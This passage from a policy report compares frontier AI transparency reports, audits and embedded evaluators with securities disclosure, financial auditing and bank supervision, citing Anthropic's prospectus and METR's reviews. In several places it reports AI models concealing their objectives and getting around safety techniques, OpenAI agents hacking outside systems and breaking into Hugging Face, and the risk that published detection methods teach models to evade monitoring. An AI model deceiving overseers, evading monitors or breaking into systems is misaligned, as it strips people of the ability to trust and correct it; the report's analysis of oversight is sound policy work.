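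*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, the company takes in $1 million, the maximum fine in California, about every eight minutes. The maximum fine in Europe, based on a year of revenue at that rate, would be about $2 billion.

California bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. But the fines apply only to large developers, and only the attorney general can sue to collect them. New York has a similar ban, but the law firm Davis Polk points out that the Act provides no way to enforce it. New York can use the Act to penalise a large developer for misleading the public about whether it follows its own framework, but not to penalise a false statement that a model is harmless.

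An employee may be the only person who knows that a report leaves out something important. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. California protects employees who work on safety from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation. Legislators removed contractors from that protection, and the New York law has no whistleblower protection. A share of the fine would offer little encouragement in California, where 30 per cent of the maximum fine is $300,000.

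### How much developers disclose

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas", including training data, safety practices and the effects of models after release. It recommended that policymakers develop clear standards for what companies publish. California later passed SB 53, which followed much of the report's advice but, as the Assembly committee noted, prescribed no particular standards. Companies can therefore comply by publishing reports that are hard to compare.

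The 2025 *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Alexander Wan and colleagues, scored 13 companies on a 100-point scale for how much they disclosed about how they built their main models, what the models could do and how people used them. The average was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power and what happened after release.

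Part of the fall reflects tougher questions and a different group of companies. The index also covers much more than catastrophic risk, and IBM's high score doesn't show that its models are safer than other companies' models. Wan and colleagues scored the companies before SB 53 took effect, so their figures are more useful as a baseline than as evidence of the law's effects. California must publish its first annual reports on incidents and on employees' complaints by January 2027, but nobody has to report on whether developers' published documents are complete.

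Companies can also publish a great deal that outsiders can't check. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators continuing access to verify whether the company kept its safety commitments. Longer disclosures from the company wouldn't provide the same assurance, because its own staff would still decide what to include.

### Who acts on a system card

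When an AI developer publishes a worrying system card, nothing happens that is comparable to the market's response to a worrying financial report. Investors who read the financial report can sell their shares. If enough do, the share price falls, which hurts managers who are paid in shares and makes it more expensive for the company to raise money. Investors who never read the report also benefit, because they trade at a price that reflects it.

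Business customers can switch suppliers, but they mostly care about risks to themselves. A bank choosing a coding agent will want to know whether it leaks data, but has much less reason to ask whether a stranger could use the same model to build a weapon. Insurers have more reason to care about harm to strangers, because they may have to pay for it. However, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. An insurer that caps its payments at a small part of the possible damage has little reason to price the rest.

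Researchers and journalists read system cards closely, and AI models can now help them search long documents, which reduces the overload that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe. But critics can only embarrass a developer, and SB 53 doesn't let any official stop a release on the grounds that an honest report describes an alarming danger.

A disclosure rule for AI needs a regulator that must read the disclosures and respond to them. The SEC must review every listed company's filings at least once every three years, and it eventually publishes its staff's questions and the company's answers. There are so few frontier developers that an AI agency could review every transparency report. It could question developers and later publish the exchange, as the SEC does, and state in writing whether it objected to a model's release. Its objection would carry more weight if it could also block the release.

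The agency would need time to read the report. Investors had 24 days between the publication of Anthropic's prospectus and the first day of trading. California allows a developer to publish its transparency report when it releases the model, which is too late for readers to influence the decision to release it. A rule could require a nearly complete report two weeks before release and a short list of changes on release day. Two weeks is a noticeable delay when developers release models every couple of months, but much of it could overlap with the final tests.

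### Materiality when strangers bear the harm

Financial materiality can miss the worst dangers because shareholders can't lose more than their shares are worth. Let *p* be the chance of an accident, *H* the harm it would cause and *V* the value of the company. Even if courts made the company pay for everything, the expected losses would be:

Shareholders: *p* × the smaller of *H* and *V*

Everyone: *p* × *H*

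If a company is worth $100 billion and a fault has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $2 trillion in harm, the shareholders' expected loss is $100 million, or 0.1 per cent of the company's value. The company's lawyers might reasonably debate whether that is material. The expected harm to everyone is $2 billion, 20 times as much. Investors with shares in many companies would also suffer from the wider damage, but the usual legal test of materiality concerns their decisions about this company's shares.

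The state laws are meant to protect the public, and California's SB 53 expressly excludes a fall in share prices from the damage it counts. But it repeatedly uses "material" and "materially" without defining either. A company's lawyers may therefore ask whether the information would matter to an investor, because that is the test they know best.

A drafter could adapt the *TSC* test so that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a competent safety reviewer would consider it important in judging the danger to people outside the company. The law could also name some facts that are always material, such as a safeguard that failed its last test, an evaluator who didn't get the access they asked for, or a change to the model after testing. Developers would then have to report those facts even if they had said nothing misleading about them.

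### What is too dangerous to publish

Some of the most important facts about a model would help an attacker. Companies can black out parts of the contracts they file with the SEC, but generally only parts that aren't material. AI developers sometimes need to withhold a fact because it matters so much. Publishing also carries a risk that companies in other industries rarely face, because developers train models on text from the internet. A detailed account of how staff catch a misbehaving model could teach later models how to avoid being caught.

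The public can usually learn how serious a problem is without learning how to exploit it:

| Subject | Public version | Full version for officials and independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for weapons | The dangers tested, overall results and a comparison with human experts | The questions and the steps the model helped with |
| Ways around the safeguards | How many testers found, how serious they were and how many still work | The exact wording |
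| Security of the weights | The standard met, who checked it and when | Network plans and known weaknesses |
| Monitoring of agents | How often testers avoided detection | The methods they used |
| Private benchmarks | The abilities measured, number of tasks and scores | The tasks and answers |

California allows developers to redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the original for five years, but the law doesn't require them to show it to anyone. A developer could remove an embarrassing result along with a dangerous one, and readers couldn't tell. An official or an auditor should read both versions and confirm that the public one gives a fair impression. Trade secret claims need particular scrutiny, because almost any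 fact about a frontier model has some value to a competitor.

### What a stock-market listing adds

Several frontier developers now fall under securities law as well. Google and Meta have been listed for years. SpaceX, which owns xAI according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), went public in June. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI submitted confidential paperwork to the SEC in June, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that Altman has since ruled out a 2026 listing because of the work that safety and alignment will require. Until it lists, OpenAI won't have to file the regular public reports that Anthropic must now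 file.

Anthropic's prospectus has about 94 pages of risks and warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". According to Nolan, it also says that the company's models write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. It adds that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

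The risk section of Anthropic's IPO prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Reading it at 240 words a minute would take nearly five hours, so few investors will have read all of it. Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and concluded that much of it was boilerplate and that it played down the danger. A long list of general warnings can protect a company from lawsuits whether or not it helps anyone estimate a risk.

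Securities law limits vague warnings. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors its users' data might be misused when it already knew that a developer had misused it. A listed AI company would run the same legal risk if it warned only that its agents might escape their test environment after some already had.

Shareholder lawsuits also put far more money at stake than the state fines. If news of a hidden safety problem cut the value of a $1.5 trillion company by 1 per cent, shareholders would lose $15 billion. Only those who had bought at the inflated price could recover money, and they would have to prove their case. Even so, a settlement for a small part of the loss could exceed any fine under the state laws. Since September 2025 the SEC has been willing to let companies go public even if their charters send such claims to private arbitration, which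 could weaken the threat of these lawsuits.

Investors may have less influence over Anthropic than over most listed companies. Mowshowitz reports that a special class of shares will let the founders largely run the company indefinitely. Other shareholders who dislike a safety decision can sell their shares but can't easily overrule it.

Boeing was a listed company when it developed the 737 MAX, but its duty to inform investors didn't bring the flaw in MCAS to light before the first crash. In September 2022, three and a half years after the second crash, Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the aircraft's safety. The SEC put the penalties into a fund to compensate investors.

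## Auditing what developers disclose

American law requires every company with publicly traded shares to have an outside accounting firm examine its annual accounts and publish an opinion on them, so investors don't have to rely only on the company's word. No American law in force requires a similar check on a frontier developer's risk report, though Illinois will require annual audits from 2028.

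### How a financial audit works

A large company records millions of transactions a year, so its auditor can't recheck them all. The auditor starts by asking which figures are most likely to be wrong. Cash in the bank is usually easy to verify, while revenue that managers estimate, and that decides their bonuses, needs more attention. Auditors plan the work with a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

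Inherent risk is the chance that a figure would be materially wrong if nobody checked it. Control risk is the chance that the company's own checks would miss the error, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would miss it too. Suppose the auditor will accept an overall risk of 5 per cent and puts the inherent risk at 80 per cent. If the company's checks miss a quarter of errors, the auditor's tests can miss up to 25 per cent of those missed errors. If the company's checks catch nothing, the auditor's tests can miss only about 6 per cent, so the auditor has to do much more testing.

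The auditor therefore tests the company's controls, for instance by picking some payments and checking that a second person approved each one. The auditor then samples the transactions themselves. If 2 per cent of a company's invoices were false, a random sample of 150 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

An auditor's best evidence comes from outside the company being audited. The German payments firm Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after €1.9 billion of its reported cash turned out not to exist. According to the Financial Times, Wirecard's auditor, EY, had gone years without checking with the Singapore bank that supposedly held much of the money.

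An auditor's clean opinion gives "reasonable assurance" that the accounts are free of material error, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. An auditor can also give a qualified opinion, which accepts the accounts except for a stated problem, or an adverse opinion, which rejects them. An auditor who can't get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion.

### What happens when the client pays

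The company under audit pays the auditor and can hire a different one next year. Enron, a Texas energy company, paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $52 million in 2000, including $27 million for consulting and other non-audit work. Enron was hiding debts and losses in partnerships that it left out of its accounts. Carl Bass, an Andersen partner who advised colleagues on difficult accounting questions, objected to some of the transactions. Enron complained about him, and in early 2001 Andersen took him off its Enron work. Senior partners had recently discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year.

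That November, Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by nearly $600 million, and it went bankrupt in December. Andersen collapsed the following year. Enron had provided well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a scandal could hurt the firm far more than losing Enron would. But the partners in Houston who made the decisions depended heavily on Enron.

Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, had a similar conflict of interest. Investors originally paid for ratings, but in 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and its rival S&P followed in 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie, in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average. After S&P began charging them too,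 its ratings rose to match Moody's.

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate securities built from home loans, and could switch to another agency if they disliked the rating. The official Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that Moody's gave its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of those it had rated triple-A in 2006. The fees were only part of the reason the ratings were too high, because the agencies' models also badly underestimated how far house prices could fall.

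### What Congress changed after Enron

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made executives certify their company's reports and banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. A committee of independent directors, not the managers, now hires the auditor and sets its fee. The partner in charge must hand over the audit after five years, and a member of the audit team must wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client. Misleading an auditor to distort the accounts is illegal. For larger companies, the auditor must also give an opinion on the controls over financial reporting.

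The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to write auditing standards, inspect audit firms and punish bad work. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so its inspectors don't depend on the audit firms for money. They inspect the largest firms every year and others at least once every three years, re-examining a selection of audits.

Two decades after the reform, PCAOB staff were still finding many audits in which the auditor had not collected enough evidence to support its opinion. This was true of 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. The rate at the four largest US firms fell from 26 to 20 per cent. These figures don't mean the accounts were wrong, and they overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors deliberately choose many risky ones.

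The inspections seem to improve audits. Some foreign governments long refused to let the PCAOB inspect audit firms in their countries. Phillip Lamoreaux used those firms as a comparison group in a 2016 study and found that auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and more doubts about whether clients would survive. But firms can try to cheat. KPMG hired former PCAOB staff, obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, and revised some of its paperwork before the inspectors arrived. It paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

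The board has political opponents too. In 2025 the House voted to abolish it and move its work to the SEC, but the provision didn't pass the Senate. The board continued under new leadership, and its budget for 2026 was cut by about 9 per cent.

### The experiment in Gujarat

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their own auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a more radical change in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The Indian state of Gujarat required factories with a high potential to pollute to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions and reported to the state regulator. Working with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year trial at 473 factories and randomly assigned about half to a new system.

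Under the new system, the researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random and paid every auditor the same fee from a central pool. Other engineers later repeated the measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true share was 59 per cent. Suspiciously many readings fell just below the limit. The new system made auditors 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once became more honest only in their work under the new one. Factories in the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

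This study is the best evidence that changing who chooses and pays an auditor can change both the reports and the underlying harm. But it tested several changes together, so the effect of random assignment without the back-checks is unknown. The back-checks worked because a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney and expect a similar reading. The factories had a reason to respond because the regulator could shut down serious violators.

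### A scheme for auditing frontier developers

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed plan for auditing AI developers. An auditor would verify a developer's safety and security claims and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover the whole company, including internal deployment, protection of model weights and how managers make safety decisions, because testing one model can miss dangers that arise elsewhere.

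The plan grades audits by how much a reader can rely on them:

| AI Assurance Level | What the auditor can do | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assess particular systems, relying heavily on what the company provides | Yes; the best current practice |
| 2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
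| 3 | Take few assumptions on trust across the company's systems and processes | No |
| 4 | Rule out deception by the company on anything material | No |

Auditors would get more access at higher levels. This could include a model's internal workings, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. A few members of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI model might summarise data that no outsider could see.

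A financial audit covers a year that has already ended, but an AI developer may change its model or filters the week after an audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit report to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when any of them fails. Major releases and serious incidents would trigger new reviews, and software would check for smaller changes in between.

The levels are useful because the word "audited" alone could describe anything from a week of testing a chatbot to a year of work inside the company. But some of the paper's authors work at METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models and could gain work from an audit requirement. The paper also acknowledges that the strongest forms of assurance need techniques that nobody has developed.

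### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what an outside check can already achieve. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this claim partly on a survey of staff who used the models. METR found that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed only because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

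In its next report, a 186-page document published in August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse had a gap for 11 months before the company noticed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims, including that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that severe, hidden misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely".

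*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment of that case in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. After Anthropic commented, the reviewers changed some wording and clarified some points but kept their conclusions.

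METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the report's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After reading examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

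An accountant who finds the evidence far from adequate cannot give a clean opinion, even if they suspect the accounts are right. METR's verdict is easy to misread as a clean opinion because METR agreed with the headline rating. An AI audit should state separately whether the auditor thinks the conclusion is true and whether the company's evidence supports it. The reason for agreement also matters, because if the auditor agrees on the grounds that the model's abilities are limited, that may not hold for the next model.

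METR had much more access for its next study, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks at the company, where they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

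Giving METR more access did not give the public more evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR had the right to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

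### Choosing and paying the evaluators

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence rules for accountants, that it has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has criticised Anthropic, so it doesn't simply approve what it is given. But Gyges is right about the authority, because a company that dislikes a review can decline to arrange the next one.

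Anthropic is also working on embedded evaluation with Accenture, a consulting firm that helps businesses adopt AI. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work, though the company says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. The rules that followed Enron barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audited. An AI law would need an equivalent rule, and should also cover evaluators who earn money by selling or installing the developer's products.

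The main danger is evaluator shopping, in which a developer picks whoever will ask the least and judge most leniently. To counter this, Anthropic's June framework suggests that evaluators certify their independence and perhaps be licensed by the government. A common industry fund or the government could pay them. Agencies could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning, and assign the highest-rated to developers at random, especially when the stakes are high. Evaluators would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish their concerns, including about how the developer treated them.

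Brundage and colleagues would add standard contract terms, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body like the PCAOB to audit the auditors. Evaluators have also begun to write their own rules. Dave and colleagues mention minimum conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum that cover access to models, payment that depends on results, and when an evaluator should step aside.

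Licensing can exclude unqualified firms, but a licensed firm may still want to please its client, as Arthur Andersen did. The Gujarat result matters because pooled funding and random assignment address that incentive directly. Both measures are harder to enact than licensing. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign rating agencies to certain new securities, so that banks could no longer choose the agency. The final law required the SEC to study the idea first, and the SEC published its study in 2012 but never adopted the system.

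Random assignment also needs several evaluators to choose from. If only two organisations can test for biological weapons, a draw between them changes little. Back-checks would be easier to arrange. Five developers that each published a risk report every six months would produce ten reviews a year. If a government team gave each review a one-in-five chance of being repeated, an evaluator who wrote five dishonest reviews would have a 67 per cent chance of facing at least one back-check. If each review had a one-in-two chance, that figure would rise to 97 per cent, and the team would repeat an average of only five reviews a year.

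### What money and law could supply

| What a financial auditor has | What an AI evaluator has | What could close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| A legal duty on the client to have an audit | Access by agreement, which the developer can end | Law |
| Freedom to publish an opinion | Contracts that may let the developer veto or redact it | Law |
| Large firms with thousands of trained staff | A few small teams | Money, over several years |
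| Records that outsiders can confirm | Mostly the developer's own logs and tests | Law, in part |
| Detailed accounting standards | No settled way to measure the risk of losing control | Research |

Access is the easiest problem to fix. A statute could give an auditor the right to see documents, test models and interview staff and, like Sarbanes-Oxley, make it an offence to mislead the auditor. It could also abolish the developer's veto and let an official settle disputes over redactions.

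Money would help with staffing. METR's 11 weeks of work came to about half a year of one person's time, whereas the audit of a large listed company can take tens of thousands of hours. A levy of 0.1 per cent on Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, would raise about $67 million a year. At $500,000 a person, that would pay for more than 130 evaluators. Hiring them would take time, because many of the people with the right skills already work for the developers.

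Financial auditors can check a company's records with its bank, which has no reason to confirm a false balance, but often no outsider can confirm what a model did on a developer's own computers. Cloud companies could confirm how much computing power a developer had rented, and customers could supply some records of real use. The law could also require developers to keep logs that staff can't alter without leaving a trace.

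The lack of standards is the most serious gap. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring the danger. An accountant can establish whether a company had $2 billion in the bank on 31 December, but nobody can establish in the same way whether severe misalignment is "very unlikely". Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, thinks evaluators should spend less effort verifying claims and more investigating the danger as scientists would. Cotra also thinks they should publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other researchers can judge both the company and the evaluator.

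Brundage and colleagues argue that many important details have to stay confidential, so somebody must check them on the public's behalf. This argument and the call for openness both hold, but for different parts of a risk report. Many of the report's statements are factual, and an auditor could check them now. These include whether the developer tested the version it released, whether it reported the tests that the model failed, and whether the safeguards worked throughout the period. Someone who sent test requests through Anthropic's classifiers every month might have found the 11-month gap within weeks. METR caught the miscounted survey answer by the same kind of checking, and a second evaluator could repeat the check and expect the same result.

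An audit law could start by requiring a formal opinion on those facts and penalizing auditors who sign without enough evidence. For the danger of losing control, it should require a published expert judgment, with the reasons and main uncertainties, and forbid the developer from advertising it as a certificate of safety. Illinois's audit requirement begins in January 2028, which leaves about a year to write the first standards for auditing the facts.

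## Supervising a developer from inside

An auditor checks what a company has already reported, and a regulator can enforce a rule only against conduct the rule already covers. Bank supervisors can step in earlier. They have continuing access to a bank's records and staff, judge for themselves whether its managers are running it safely, and can press for changes even if the bank has broken no rule.

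Supervisors inside an AI developer might learn of a danger while its staff were still arguing about it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An examiner who read internal messages might have seen those warnings, which tests of a finished model would not have revealed.

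### How bank examiners work

The largest American banks each have their own team of supervisors. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 people to each of the eight most important banking groups. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) also keeps examiners in offices inside the biggest national banks. Examiners read regular reports on the bank's risks, some of them daily, and meet its managers and directors. They mostly examine how the bank controls its risks, but they can also investigate a subject in depth, for example by rechecking a sample of loans.

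Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, loans, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes, and also give it an overall rating. The bank may not reveal its ratings, partly because news of a bad one could make depositors rush to withdraw their money. A poor rating can still raise the bank's insurance premiums and keep it from buying other banks.

When examiners find a weakness, they can send the bank's board a "matter requiring attention", which the bank must fix by an agreed date. They have a more urgent version for serious problems. If the bank doesn't act, its supervisors can escalate to a private written agreement, then a public order, and then fines, the removal of managers or limits on the business. In 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing after the bank's staff had opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't asked for.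 The limit lasted until 2025.

Supervision seems to reduce risk. In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (2020), Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used the fact that each of the Federal Reserve's 12 districts gives its largest banks extra attention. A bank can therefore get more supervision than a bank of the same size in a district with bigger banks. The more closely supervised banks had less risky loans and steadier earnings, and they grew as fast as the others. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied what happened when a supervisor of savings institutions lost most of its examiners in a 1983 move from Little Rock to Dallas. The institutions it oversaw then took more risks and failed more often than those elsewhere.

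### How FINRA works under the SEC

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation that supervises brokers. Almost every firm that trades securities for the public must join it and pay its fees. Its board must have more public members than industry members. FINRA examines each firm at least once every four years, and the riskiest ones every year. It can demand documents and testimony, and its software searches trading records for signs of manipulation. It can fine, suspend or expel a firm, which can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. The SEC must also approve most of FINRA's rules.

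Government oversight is legally important as well as useful. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body acting alone could then put the firm out of business. A private AI regulator that could block a model would face the same objection unless a government agency could review the order before it took effect.

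FINRA's critics say it is too gentle with the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, as saying that some large brokers find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine of several million dollars than to comply properly. Kahn also cites SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises securities litigation firms. SLCG found that FINRA labelled no firms "restricted" in the first year it had the power to do so, although SLCG thought at least 13 high-risk firms qualified.

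### How supervisors failed at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took in large deposits from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Federal insurance covered only a small part of the deposits, so customers had good reason to pull their money out at the first sign of trouble. On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on its investments. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were trying to withdraw another $100 billion when California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

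Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published its own review, led by its vice chair for supervision, Michael Barr. It shows that supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses. In November 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank planned for a shortage of cash. In May 2022 they criticised its board, risk management and internal audit. When the bank's model showed too much exposure to interest rates, managers changed the model's assumptions instead of reducing the exposure. When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

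But supervisors did not force the bank to make the repairs. They kept its ratings satisfactory until the summer of 2022. That August they began preparing a formal agreement with the bank, and they also planned to lower its rating for interest-rate risk. The bank failed before they had delivered the agreement or lowered the rating.

The review gives several reasons. The bank had tripled in size in two years and moved to a new supervisory team. Supervisors did not grasp how serious its problems were, and they delayed acting so they could gather more evidence. Barr also blamed a shift towards lighter supervision after 2018, when Congress relaxed the rules for banks of this size. Randal Quarles, who had held Barr's job during that period, rejected this explanation.

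### Deference at the New York Fed

In 2009 the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, mostly staff, who described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks, feared contradicting their bosses and softened findings until everyone could agree. One said, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." So few interviews can't establish how often this happened, but the staff's candour makes the report hard to dismiss.

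The New York Fed then hired more specialist examiners. One of them, Carmen Segarra, lost her job in 2012 after seven months. She said her managers had pressed her to change a critical finding about Goldman Sachs, and she released secret recordings of meetings to support her account. The New York Fed denied that she lost her job because of the finding, and a court dismissed her lawsuit without deciding who was right about Goldman.

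Supervisors' leniency can be measured where two agencies examine the same bank. Many state-chartered banks alternate between federal and state examiners on a fixed schedule. In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Sumit Agarwal and colleagues found that federal examiners were about twice as likely as state examiners to lower a bank's rating. Since both examined the same banks, the difference came from the supervisors. State agencies were more lenient partly because they worried about the local economy and had fewer resources.

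### Hassabis's standards body and the Treasury plan

Hassabis published his plan for a frontier AI standards body on 14 July 2026. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, most of the body's board would be independent, and its members would include Turing Award winners and other experts as well as representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release to be tested for deception and for dangerous cyber and biological abilities. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", frontier models from any country would have to pass them before being offered in the United States. The body could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew.

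Kahn reports that other technology executives praised the plan, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, and so did even David Sacks, a Trump adviser who usually opposes technology regulation. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio objected that the plan needed a precise timetable for making the tests compulsory, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

Hassabis borrowed FINRA's funding model and legal form, but much less of its examination work. The body he proposed would mainly test models shortly before release. FINRA's examiners look at how a firm behaves throughout the year, and examining an AI developer that way would include looking at training and internal deployment.

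Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a similar plan for a regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan, and that nobody had settled how to fund the body or what it would test. Officials later drafted an executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An order alone might not have achieved much, because the SEC's authority over FINRA comes from a statute about securities firms. Making AI developers join a similar body would probably require a new statute.

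### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, citing bank supervisors as a precedent. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. The arrangement with Accenture followed on 18 September. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents broke into in July.

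METR has six people at Anthropic, who use the company's equipment and offices. Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. But it can require them to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

That power matters most when the evidence is ambiguous. In its November study of AI research at Anthropic, METR noted that much of the evidence the company removed had several plausible interpretations, and that some of it was hard to describe without revealing it. Outside experts, who never saw that evidence, might have interpreted it differently.

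The evaluators can see inside the company as a bank examiner would, but they lack an examiner's authority. Anthropic chose them and can end the arrangement, and they can't order it to fix anything. Their work also provides no information about companies that don't invite evaluators in. In November Amodei proposed writing embedded evaluators into federal law, which could solve both problems if the law also gave a public agency the power to act on what the evaluators found.

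### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

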